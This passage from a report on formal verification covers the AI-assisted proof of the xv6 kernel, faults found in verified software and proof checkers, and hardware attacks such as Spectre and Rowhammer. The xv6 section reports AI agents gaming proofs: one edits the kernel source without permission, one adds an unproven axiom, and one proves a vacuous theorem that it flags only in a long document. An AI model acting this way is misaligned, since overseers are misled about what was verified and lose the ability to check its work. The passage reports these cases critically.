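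The same bookkeeping works for disk transfers. The driver gives up ownership of a piece of memory when it instructs the controller to use that memory, and regains ownership when the transfer is complete. The proof of each instruction allows for any number of interrupts to arrive before the instruction runs, and for the interrupted work to resume on a different core.

The proof needs a further argument to cover power failures. When a program changes a file, xv6 first writes the new data to a separate area of the disk, the log, and then writes a header that lists the changes. After a crash, the kernel carries out the changes listed in the header, so the header must never be half old and half new. The model assumes that the disk writes each sector completely or not at all, but the block with the header is two sectors long. The proof works because the header fits into the first 124 bytes, which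 lie in one sector, and the recovery code reads nothing else in the block.

### The "echo hello world" theorem

The main theorem concerns only what someone at the console could see: the machine switching on and off, the characters typed and the characters printed. If the user types `echo hello world`, the correct response is `hello world`. The theorem also covers several small programs that users can combine, and files that survive a restart. For example, if a user stores the word "again" in a file, switches the machine off and on, and searches the file for lines containing "a", the only correct answer is `again`.

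| | Examples |
|---|---|
| Allowed | The expected output; an error message because memory ran out; no output |
| Forbidden | Printing `bar` after the user typed `echo foo`; a bogus message at startup |
| Unspecified until the next restart | Any output after the user runs an unverified program in xv6's sandbox |
| Unspecified even after a restart | Any output after the user overwrites the shell, the program that reads commands |

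In the unspecified cases the kernel's own invariants still hold, because a separate theorem covers arbitrary user code.

This short statement depends on most of the kernel. The right output appears only if the file system returns the right program, the kernel loads it into the right memory, and nothing overwrites it in the meantime. But a kernel can satisfy the theorem and still behave oddly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that a request to terminate program number 0, which does not exist, would terminate some future program as soon as it started. This behavior broke none of the kernel's safety invariants, but they noticed it because it made the specification of that request look strange.

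The theorem is a safety property, so it doesn't guarantee progress. A machine that never prints anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator and saw it respond, so xv6 doesn't satisfy the theorem merely by staying silent, but this doesn't show that it always responds. The proof also requires the kernel to acquire its locks in a consistent order, which in practice prevents deadlocks in which two cores wait for each other forever, though the main theorem doesn't include this.

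It does not guarantee secrecy either, because it applies to each run separately and lets a sandboxed program output anything, including another program's secret.

A sceptical reader must examine the definitions behind the theorem statement, which take up 4,627 lines. About 3,000 lines describe memory and devices, and about 1,600 describe what the commands may print. This count excludes the official processor model, which adds 21,212 lines in Rocq. That is a lot to trust, though many other people use and examine the model.

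### What the AI agents did, and where people intervened

The whole development has 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote about 1.27 million of them, and conversion tools generated the rest. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. The surviving records contain 6,058 instructions from the two researchers, half of them no longer than 13 words. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting cloud computers cost extra.

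Even if both researchers had worked on nothing else, that would be a little over half a person-year, compared with eleven person-years for the seL4-specific part of the 2009 proof. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' contribution, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on a mature logic and an existing processor model, but the reduction in effort is still very large.

The work uncovered 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in a search program, and two in the processor model and its translation into Lean. One kernel bug let a user create so many names for a file that the count overflowed and became negative, and deleting a name then crashed the system. Another let a processor run instructions left over from an earlier program.

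The agents were good at proving precise statements but poor at choosing which statements to prove. At first they described the file system as the raw contents of disk blocks, and the proofs became unmanageable. The researchers made them introduce abstract files and directories, and then the agents could complete the proofs. Sometimes an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, so the researchers threw the work away and started again with a more precise request. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each.

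Agents also found ways to finish a proof without proving what the researchers wanted. This happened twice with the function that reserves a disk record for a new file. The agent had to show that no other program could change the record before the function had finished with it, and failed. In one attempt, it changed the kernel's source code so that the proof would work. The researchers noticed because the agent had no permission to change the official copy. In another, it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, which showed up in an automatic report of all the axioms in use. The original claim was false because of a bug in a different function. When a program deleted a file, that function marked the file's record as free too early, so another program could reuse it before the first had finished. After the researchers fixed the bug, the agents could complete the proof.

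Neither safeguard would have caught the third case. The agents had proved that the file system survives crashes, using the real source code and no suspicious axiom. But their theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so no changes to the disk had to survive a crash. An agent had recorded in a long design document that the theorem was vacuous, but the researchers hadn't read all of it. They found out only when they asked whether all the projects were finished. They then had the theorem corrected so that the disk keeps its contents after a restart.

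Agents also make it practical to keep a proof about compiled bytes up to date. Almost any edit to xv6 moves machine code to new addresses and breaks many proofs. The project moved to a new version of the source 26 times. In the 25 cases that Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure, the repair took a median of 35 minutes and two instructions to the agents. The slowest repair took 12.2 hours.

### Which premises each project removes

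| Premise | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates correctly | removed in two versions | removed |
| Assembly and boot code are correct | kept | removed |
| The kernel manages address translation correctly | partly kept | removed |
| Devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory | kept | removed for the modelled disk |
| Only one core is running | kept | removed |
| The real hardware behaves like the model | kept | kept |

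xv6 comes out ahead on this list, but at the price of a far more detailed model, and each added detail can be wrong. One of the 13 bugs was in the official processor model itself, and tests against real and emulated machines exposed errors in the researchers' device models. The theorem also assumes that other cores see a core's writes in the order it made them, so it does not cover a chip that reorders writes. And it still relies on Rocq, on the tool that translates the processor model, and on a short script that copies the kernel's bytes into Rocq.

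seL4 has the stronger guarantees about the kernel itself. Its proofs show that every request to the kernel returns and, in three of the versions above, that programs cannot read one another's secrets through the modelled channels. It is also in commercial use, for instance in electric cars made by NIO, while xv6 is mainly for students. But the seL4 proofs end at the edge of a very small kernel. A file system or disk driver on seL4 is an ordinary program that needs its own proof, whereas the xv6 theorem already includes both.

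## Faults found in verified software

The seL4 Foundation knows of no functional correctness defect in its verified code since 2009. For other verified software, researchers and users have found faults in code that the proofs did not cover, in specifications, in proof tools, and in projects where nobody had run some of the proofs.

### Unverified code around a verified core

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, written in Rocq, that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. According to Donaldson (2026), the proof takes up about 32,000 of the project's 42,000 lines, and the compiler itself about 6,000. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reports the results of testing CompCert and other C compilers with a tool called Csmith. Csmith generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, and compares what the compiled programs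 print. If one compiler's version prints something different from the rest, that compiler is probably at fault.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues used Csmith to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in mainstream compilers. They also found bugs in CompCert. Its front end, which first reads and simplifies the source code, was then partly unverified and sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor also omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. After the developers verified more of the front end, Yang and colleagues tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code. They never found an error in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, although they found errors in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested.

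Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). In such a system, several computers must agree on shared data even when messages get lost. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading code and running tests. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in verification tools. In Verdi, for example, a flaw in how this layer encoded messages let a client insert extra commands into a request. The researchers also searched specifically for errors in the verified protocols and found none.

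A more recent target was lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend experiment on it. The experimenter removed all theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified, and let the agent attack what remained. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 runs. They led to two bugs:

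- The archive reader trusts the size that a file states for its own contents. If a 156-byte file claims to hold several exabytes, the program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes.
- The other bug is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every compiled Lean program relies. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program may then write far more than 23 bytes into that space.

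The experimenter meant to test only verified code, but no theorems covered the archive reader. Even someone who tries to stay within the verified code can misjudge where it ends.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but this is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because Lean protects ordinary programs from illegal memory accesses even without proofs. The testing tools also checked mainly for crashes and illegal accesses, so they could easily have missed a bug that made the decompressor return the wrong data.

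*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of use of HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers wrote and verified it in F*, a language for both programs and proofs, and a tool converts their 245,000 lines into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C adapt the result to different platforms. The developers twice found mistakes in their specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, even though it is little more than 1% as long as the generated code. Bhargavan does not say how many bugs they found, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

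### The libcrux vulnerabilities

Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also developed libcrux, a younger cryptographic library in Rust. In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software began publishing faults in libcrux and in hpke-rs, a companion library for encrypting messages to a recipient's public key. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. One, a mix-up over the order in which a machine stores the bytes of a number, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

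Another of the nine is an integer overflow, like the one in Bentley's binary search. Many encryption schemes need a fresh number, a *nonce*, for every message. hpke-rs derived the nonce from a 32-bit counter, which silently returned to 0 after 2^32 messages, so the nonces began to repeat. With one common cipher, an attacker who sees a repeat can recover a key and forge messages. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the fault critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Few users will send four billion messages in one session. A wider counter or an overflow check would have prevented the reuse.

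Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports five more faults in related projects. The simplest is in code that connects libcrux to a library for encrypted web connections. One type of signature consists of two 32-byte numbers, and the standard encoding puts an extra zero byte in front of any number whose first bit is 1. The connecting code rejected the resulting 33-byte numbers. Each number has a one-half chance of starting with 1, and the code accepted a signature only if neither number did, so it rejected three-quarters of all valid signatures of this type. An ordinary test with a few dozen signatures would almost certainly have caught this.

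### Wrong and missing specifications

The other four of Kobeissi's thirteen vulnerabilities are in specifications and proofs. Three of them concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers from 0 to 3,328 into d bits and later expands them again. The standard's rule for expanding a compressed number y is

Decompress(y) = (3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.

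Adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down gives the quotient rounded to the nearest whole number. For decompression, the libcrux specification instead added 1,664, the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gave 832. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is right for four of them, but for d = 11 the formulas differ on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

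The second faulty specification left out a conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial, so it added values in different representations, like adding miles to kilometres. In both cases the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. No one could have completed a proof that they matched, and an honest attempt would have exposed the mistakes.

The third fault was a false lemma that every 12-bit value from 0 to 4,095 fits in a single bit. The fourth, in the proofs for the digital signature standard ML-DSA, was a wrong description of a processor's multiplication instruction. Such descriptions were axioms in Libcrux's proofs, so any proof that relied on this one had a false premise.

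Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, searched systematically for specification errors in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. A candidate system must write its own specification, prove it equivalent to the reference, and then write a program and prove that correct. Sosso and colleagues ran three AI systems on every problem and investigated the failures. They found that the reference specifications for 80 problems were arguably wrong. In another 13, the English allowed a second reasonable reading, which the benchmark marked as wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all these findings.

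Many of the reference specifications were too permissive, for example because they didn't specify behavior on unusual inputs. An extreme example from the newsletter Computer Things is a function called `inc` that subtracts 1. It provably meets its only formal requirement, which is to take an integer and return an integer. A real protocol can have the same problem. Researchers broke WPA2, the Wi-Fi security protocol, in 2017, but the proofs about it remained true.

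A specification can also be *vacuous*, which means that its assumptions can never all be true, as with the false algebra about 3^x = 5. Here is a shorter example in Lean:

```
theorem nonsense (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The first line is the claim that any natural number n below zero equals n + 1, and the second is the proof, which works because no natural number is below zero. The first crash-safety theorem for xv6 was also empty, but because its assumptions excluded the changes that should have survived a crash. CLEVER's scoring has a related weakness. If nothing can satisfy the reference specification, any other impossible specification is equivalent to it and gets full marks.

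One remedy is to give an example in which all the assumptions hold. Another is to try to verify code with known faults and check that the attempt fails. Google DeepMind did this in its work on Signal. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes *Wired* as reporting that the company's tool could not verify old versions of the protocol with known vulnerabilities, and correctly identified the faults. This shows that the specification excludes those faults, though it may still permit others.

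### Proofs that nobody ran

The errors in libcrux's specifications went unnoticed for so long because the project's build system skipped the proofs that would have exposed them. F* can *admit* a module, meaning it accepts the module's claims without checking them. Libcrux admitted a list of "slow" modules by default, including the one with the false lemma. Symbolic Software searched the whole repository and found no automated check that enabled the full proofs. The project's status page marked the module with the false lemma "yes" for correctness, although a comment in the file itself gave a weaker status.

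Bhargavan had written that every change to the repository "must reverify all the code" before the developers accept it, but this cannot be true of modules that the build admits without verifying. Symbolic Software quotes the settings line by line, so its account is better supported. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly favours Kobeissi, reports that the checked proofs cover only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code.

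Developers on any project are tempted to skip slow proofs, and a cryptographic library changes often. Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. Amazon managed the failures better because it documented what its proofs covered and ran them automatically.

### Where the libcrux dispute stands

On 12 February Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software replied by citing three of the four faults in specifications and proofs. It also complained that he had discussed only two of the six vulnerabilities then public and left out the most serious, the repeated nonces.

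Bhargavan's statement is defensible if "verified code" means Rust code with a completed proof, since none of the four faults made such code give a wrong result. He had also told readers that libcrux was a pre-release library, that much of it was unverified, and that they should contact Cryspen before relying on it. But a user who read "yes" on the status page would reasonably have expected a checked proof that the code met the published standard, and some modules had none. Kobeissi is right that a missing proof of this kind is a failure of verification even if the program computes the right answer.

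The two sides also argued over how Kobeissi disclosed the faults. Symbolic Software wrote in March that Cryspen had closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and then copied the fixes without credit. Cryspen called the disclosures irresponsible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer whose own bug report had started the affair, defended the maintainers and thought Kobeissi lacked good faith, according to Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports*.

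Much of this has since been settled in Kobeissi's favour. GCVE's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* (2026), a copy of Cryspen's advisory for hpke-rs, now credits him with two of the reports. By late March Cryspen had also filed public advisories with the severity ratings he had proposed, according to flyingpenguin, and Bhargavan had conceded to *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories". When Kobeissi revised his paper in June, he kept his central charge that Cryspen had overstated what it had verified. That month Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a new company, CE Labs (*Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), so later versions of Kobeissi's texts use that name. Hardly anyone now disputes the individual faults, but there is still disagreement about whether a wrong specification counts as a bug in verified code.

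### Faults in the proof tools

A proof checker is small compared with the programs people verify, but it can still have bugs. In the summer of 2026 several people, most of them working with AI, found ways to make Lean accept a proof of a false statement. One result was a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after the report.

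The 21 August release notes from Lean (2026) list further repairs. Some fixed faults in the checker's own logic. OpenAI's internal models found one of these faults, and an OpenAI agent then built two false proofs that exploited it. Other repairs fixed software that the checker relies on. An outdated arithmetic library could return wrong results in rare cases, and a 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt the checker's memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

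The standard defence is to run a second, independently written checker, and this caught several of these false proofs. But nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, also accepted one false proof. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", showed that a single file could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

Lean users can make a proof depend on more than the proof checker by using `native_decide`, a shortcut that runs a compiled program and accepts the result as an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a function that extracts part of a string. If the starting position was extremely large, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and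 Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean lists the extra axiom when a user asks what the proof depends on, as it did when one of the xv6 agents tried something similar.

Translators are another weak point. Libcrux's proofs are about an F* version of the program, which a tool called hax produces from the Rust code. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five insecure programs that pass ordinary tests and go through hax without a warning. Kobeissi planted these faults deliberately, so they show what hax can miss but not how often it misses faults in practice.

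These attacks on checkers were also deliberate. Computer Things describes bugs in checkers as far rarer than every other cause of failure in verified code, which fits the record of ordinary projects. That rarity is less reassuring when AI agents write the proofs, because an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something may find a fault in the checker that no human prover would find by accident.

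### How far the pattern can be trusted

Three of the studies give counts that can be sorted by cause:

| Software | Faults | In unverified code | In specifications or proofs | In tools or runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 21 | 7 | 3 |

Code with a valid, completed proof did not violate its specification in any of these 31 cases. Logic guarantees this whenever the model is accurate. The studies show that the premises of this guarantee do fail in practice, most often where verified code interacts with unverified code.

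The counts probably understate the share of faulty specifications. A fuzzer can detect a crash by itself, but someone has to read a specification and know what its author intended to see that it is wrong. When Sosso and colleagues did this for every problem in the CLEVER collection, half the specifications looked faulty. The rate is surely lower in mature projects, because trying to prove programs correct against a specification exposes many of its errors. The best earlier system had completed only one CLEVER problem from start to finish, so hardly anyone had tried this with CLEVER's specifications.

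The choice of targets also biases the evidence. Kobeissi began with a library in which others had already found a fault, and people rarely write up a weekend of fuzzing that finds nothing. Donaldson adds that the number of bugs a tester finds depends on how reliable the software already was, including how many bugs earlier testing had removed. We therefore cannot conclude from the 13 faults in libcrux and the 16 in the distributed systems which was better made, or whether either was worse than unverified software of the same size.

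The Csmith study avoids most of these problems because Yang and colleagues tested every compiler with the same kind of random programs. They found errors in all the other compilers that were absent from CompCert's verified stages. Some of the difference may be due to CompCert's simpler optimisations, but the comparison is still the best evidence in this section that proof prevents faults that testing would otherwise have found.

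## What proofs assume about hardware

Even a proof that covers every byte of a compiled program, like the one for xv6, applies to a model of the processor. The model usually follows the *instruction set*, the published rules for what each instruction does to memory and to the registers, the processor's own small stores of data. Chip designers may build a processor in any way that gives programs the results these rules prescribe, and they use this freedom to make processors faster. Modern processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called *caches*, and they start on instructions before they know whether the program will need them. Instruction sets hardly mention this machinery, called the *microarchitecture*, and most proofs leave it out, even though a program that can measure time can detect what the machinery has been doing.

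### Spectre and Meltdown

Two attacks published in January 2018 use the microarchitecture to read secrets. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, explain the first with two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Suppose array1 has 16 entries and the attacker chooses x. The check in the first line stops the program from reading beyond the array. A secret byte with the value 83 happens to lie where entry 1,000 would be, if the array were that long. In the simplest case, where the attacker can also read array2, the attack has four steps:

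1. **Training.** The attacker calls the code many times with x below 16. The processor records how each check turned out and starts to predict that this one will succeed.
2. **Speculative execution.** The attacker gets array1_size out of the cache and calls the code with x = 1,000. Fetching array1_size from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. Instead of waiting, the processor saves its registers and continues along the predicted path. It reads the secret 83, and then reads array2 at position 83 × 256 = 21,248.
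3. **A trace in the cache.** When array1_size arrives, the check fails. The processor restores its registers, and y never receives a value. But position 21,248 of array2 is now in the cache, and the processor leaves it there.
4. **A time measurement.** The attacker times a read at each of the positions 0, 256, 512 and so on up to 65,280. Only the read at 21,248 is fast, so the secret is 21,248 / 256 = 83.

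Kocher and colleagues read the whole memory of a victim program by repeating this with other values of x. The victim's code has no bug that a programmer could have found by reading it. In another version, now called Spectre v2, the attacker can choose which piece of the victim's code runs speculatively by training the processor to mispredict where a jump leads.

Meltdown does not require the attacker to train the branch predictor. A user program tries to read a kernel address, and the processor raises an error, but on the affected chips, mostly Intel's, the instructions after the forbidden read have already used the secret to load something into the cache. Kernel developers responded by unmapping most kernel memory while user programs run. This does not stop Spectre, because in that attack the victim speculatively reads memory that it is allowed to read.

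### Why a confidentiality proof can miss the leak

Suppose a proof of noninterference compares two runs, one with the secret byte 83 and the other with 84. In a model with only registers and memory, the abandoned instructions leave no trace, so the runs look identical to the attacker. On the real chip, the cache holds position 21,248 after the first run and position 21,504 after the second. Adding a cache to the model would not be enough, because the modeled attacker would also need a clock to tell the two runs apart.

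seL4's confidentiality proof is silent about Spectre for this reason: the verification "has no concept of time", as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) puts it.

Still, Spectre and Meltdown only let an attacker read. They do not make a verified kernel compute wrong results or let a program overwrite another's memory, so the theorems about functional correctness and integrity are unaffected. (An attacker who has read the administrator's password can of course log in and do the rest by ordinary means.)

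### Spectre in 2026

Most defences against Spectre v2 clear or isolate the processor's stored predictions before the kernel relies on them. In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan attack the gap between clearing a prediction and using it, which may last only a few instructions. The attacker sets a timer so that an interrupt arrives in the gap, and the kernel's interrupt-handling code then retrains the predictor. On an AMD Zen 2 processor running Linux with all the usual defences, the attack leaked kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second, with about 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it found the file containing the administrator's hashed password in 18 minutes.

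The Hacker News (2026) reports that two AMD engineers wrote a fix for Linux, dated 2 June. Intel confirmed the behaviour but considers a fix unnecessary, and Arm classes it as a type of leak that the company does not actively protect against.

More attacks followed in the autumn. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported one against the compilers that generate code on the fly in browsers and the kernel. In November, *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) described side channels in AMD server chips. Google's customers had to update their operating systems and then fully stop and restart their virtual machines.

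Spectre attacks also work on some processors that use RISC-V, the instruction set of xv6 and of one of the most fully verified versions of seL4. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated all the major Spectre variants on commercial RISC-V processors that execute instructions out of order. The researchers read Linux kernel memory on one of these processors at 338 bytes per second. Software defences written for Intel and Arm chips do not transfer directly to RISC-V.

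Denying attackers a precise clock has not worked well either. Browser makers made their timers less precise after 2018, but *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) shows how an attacker in the cloud can use remote timers instead.

### Rowhammer and direct memory access

Nearly every proof about software assumes that reading memory does not change it. Ordinary memory chips store each bit as an electric charge that slowly leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row of bits many times a second. Reading one row repeatedly speeds up the leakage in neighbouring rows, and some bits there can flip before the next refresh. Researchers demonstrated this effect, called *Rowhammer*, in 2014, and a Google team used it the following year to take over a Linux machine. Their program read only memory it was allowed to read, but those reads flipped bits in the tables that control which memory a program can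 use, which gave the program write access to all of the machine's memory.

Rowhammer is worse for a verified kernel than Spectre because it can invalidate every theorem about the kernel. The seL4 project warns that the predictions of its proofs do not apply if a cosmic ray randomly changes memory. An attacker using Rowhammer can cause such changes on purpose and has some influence over where they occur.

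Memory makers added circuits that detect heavy use of a row and refresh its neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that these circuits miss. In 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google tested 15 SK Hynix modules of DDR5, the current type of PC memory. They flipped bits in all 15 and took over a PC in under two minutes. A 2024 revision of the DDR5 standard offers a more thorough defence, an activation counter for every row, but this protects only new chips that include it.

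Devices with direct memory access, such as network cards and disk controllers, can also break a kernel's assumptions, because the processor's memory protection does not apply to them. A faulty driver or a malicious device plugged into a port can therefore overwrite the kernel. Most PCs and servers now have an *IOMMU*, a unit that checks each device's accesses against a table set up by the kernel, but it must be switched on in time. In December 2025, security researchers at the games company Riot Games reported that some motherboards from four large manufacturers indicated during start-up that this protection was active when it was not.

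The seL4 proofs assume away misbehaving devices, and the xv6 proof covers one disk controller, provided that the real one obeys the model.

### Time protection in seL4

An operating system can try to remove timing leaks by ensuring that programs never share any part of the microarchitecture whose state depends on a secret. *Time Protection* (2018) proposed this approach and tested it in an experimental version of seL4. It combines three measures:

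- The kernel divides the larger caches, which lie outside the processor core, among the domains (the groups of programs that it isolates from one another), so that none can push another's data out.
- It resets everything inside the core, such as the smallest caches and the branch predictor, whenever it switches domains.
- It then waits until a fixed time before starting the next domain. The reset takes longer when the caches hold more changed data, so its duration would otherwise be a leak of its own.

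The Intel and Arm processors in these tests had some internal state that no instruction could reset. Other researchers later added a suitable instruction to an open-source RISC-V core, which increased chip area by 0.4%.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, used Isabelle to prove a conditional theorem about the design. Roughly, if a kernel already satisfies a version of seL4's confidentiality property, touches only memory in the current domain's share of the cache, and resets and waits correctly at every switch, then no secret reaches any microarchitectural state that another domain can observe. The proof allows for every possible sequence of accesses to the addresses that the kernel might touch, so they did not have to model how a cache decides what to discard, which manufacturers rarely publish.

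They also measured one leak directly. A Trojan program sent a 1 by making a certain request to the kernel, or a 0 by doing nothing, and a spy in another domain timed the same request. When both domains used the same copy of the kernel, the spy gained about 0.01 bits per measurement. With separate copies, the result was indistinguishable from noise.

The theorem does not yet apply to seL4 itself. According to *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026), the proof that seL4's abstract specification meets the conditions was still in progress in July 2026, and the same must then be proven for the C code. The work also covers only a single core and domains that never communicate. If one domain is allowed to send data to another through shared memory, the receiver's reads change the cache in a way the sender can detect. Sison's group is now using a RISC-V design whose cache can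 clear one domain's share at a time.

### Constant-time code and how compilers undo it

Cryptographers protect keys with *constant-time* code, which never uses a secret to decide which instructions to run or which address to read, and avoids instructions whose duration depends on their inputs. For example, ML-KEM turns each secret message bit b into the number 0 or 1,665. An "if" would do this, but its timing could reveal b. The reference code instead calculates

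(−b) AND 1665

where AND works on each binary digit separately. If b is 0, then −b is all zeros and the result is 0. If b is 1, then −b is all ones and the result is 1,665. The processor performs the same steps in both cases.

A compiler may detect that only two results are possible and put the "if" back. In 2024 Antoon Purnal of the company PQShield found that some versions of the compiler Clang did this to the ML-KEM code, and he recovered a secret key within ten minutes. The C standard has no rules about timing, so Clang's change complied with it. A proof that the compiled code computes the same results as the source would not have revealed the problem. Developers therefore need to check the compiled instructions or use a compiler that provably preserves constant-time behaviour, such as a modified version of CompCert.

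Constant-time code can still leak through Spectre, because the processor may speculatively run instructions in an order the program never prescribes. One defence is to insert barrier instructions that halt speculation, but these slow the program down. *dfence* (2026) proposes finer-grained barriers that need hardware support.

### Contracts between hardware and software

Kocher and colleagues argued that a lasting solution would require instruction sets to specify what a processor may leak. Researchers have since given such *leakage contracts* a mathematical form. Let C(p, s) be everything the contract allows program p to leak when it starts in state s, and let H(p, s) be everything an attacker can measure on the actual processor. The work then splits into two proofs:

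- The chip designer proves that, for every program p and all states s and s′, if C(p, s) = C(p, s′), then H(p, s) = H(p, s′).
- The programmer proves for one program p that, if s and s′ differ only in their secrets, then C(p, s) = C(p, s′).

An attacker measures the same thing whatever the secrets are if the processor reveals only what a contract, C, lists and if nothing the program reveals under C depends on the secrets. The processor's designer is responsible for the first condition and the programmer for the second. For ordinary constant-time code, C lists the branches taken and the addresses read. Spectre shows that most fast processors reveal more than this, so C must also include the mispredicted paths, which makes the programmer's condition harder to prove. Intel and Arm publish lists of instructions whose duration, in a special mode, does not depend on the data. These lists are useful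 to cryptographers but are far from a full contract.

Verified processor designs exist too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* mentions a garage-door controller whose proof covers both the program and the processor that runs it. The processor has one core, and the proof involves no interrupts, page tables or direct memory access, so the system is much simpler than a laptop. A proof that a design follows its instruction set also does not rule out Spectre, because a processor vulnerable to Spectre still gives every program the correct results.

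### Errors in the processor model

A theorem covers a real machine only if the model allows everything the machine can do. If the model allows too much, the proof may fail, and the verifier will find out why, but if it allows too little, the proof may succeed without showing anything about what the real machine will do.

The xv6 project found an error of the first kind in the official RISC-V model. A page table lists which physical memory each program address refers to. The processor also marks each entry to show whether a program has used or changed that memory. In the model, this could go wrong as follows:

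1. Core A reads a valid entry and prepares to mark it.
2. Core B deletes the entry so that the kernel can reuse the memory.
3. Core A writes back the old entry with the new mark, without checking whether it is still valid.

The deleted entry is now back, so a program can reach memory that may belong to someone else. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed this when they could not prove their invariant about page tables. The model's developers agreed that it was an error, and the repair makes the check and the write one indivisible step.

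Kaashoek and Zeldovich's own disk model had an error of the second kind. It carried out requests in the order they arrived, but a disk may reorder them. Tests exposed this error, which a proof could not have done. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 small tests and ran them, where possible, on an emulator (a program that imitates a computer), a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor core. For each result, they tried to prove that the model could produce it. They found 35 discrepancies, some harmless, and then had to redo the disk driver's proof for a disk that reorders requests.

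The second finding about hardware was a fault in xv6's boot code. RISC-V allows two arrangements for marking page-table entries: the processor marks them itself, or it interrupts the kernel, which marks them. Under the standard, a machine starts in the second arrangement, and the kernel must set a bit to switch to the first. xv6 never set the bit and had no code for handling the interrupts, so it would have failed on hardware that follows the standard. Nobody had noticed because xv6's developers tested it only on the emulator QEMU, which starts in the first arrangement for compatibility with older software. Testing on an emulator also depends on a model of the hardware, and in this case the emulator was misleading while the formal model was right. The board used in the tests cannot mark the entries itself, so the theorem about the repaired kernel does not cover it.

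### From the design to the chip

Engineers can prove that a circuit diagram implements a processor design, but no theorem covers the factory's work of turning that diagram into silicon. Manufacturers test each chip with selected inputs and discard the chips that fail, but some defects escape the tests or develop with age. Google engineers reported in 2021 that a few processor cores per several thousand machines occasionally computed wrong results without warning. A dishonest factory could also add a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a particular input, and ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it.

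Buyers can inspect a sample of chips under a microscope, but this usually destroys them, so the chips they use are ones they have not inspected. Some cars and aircraft run the same program on two cores and compare the results at every step. This catches a random defect in one core, but not a fault that both cores share.

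## Secure boot and the origin of the running code

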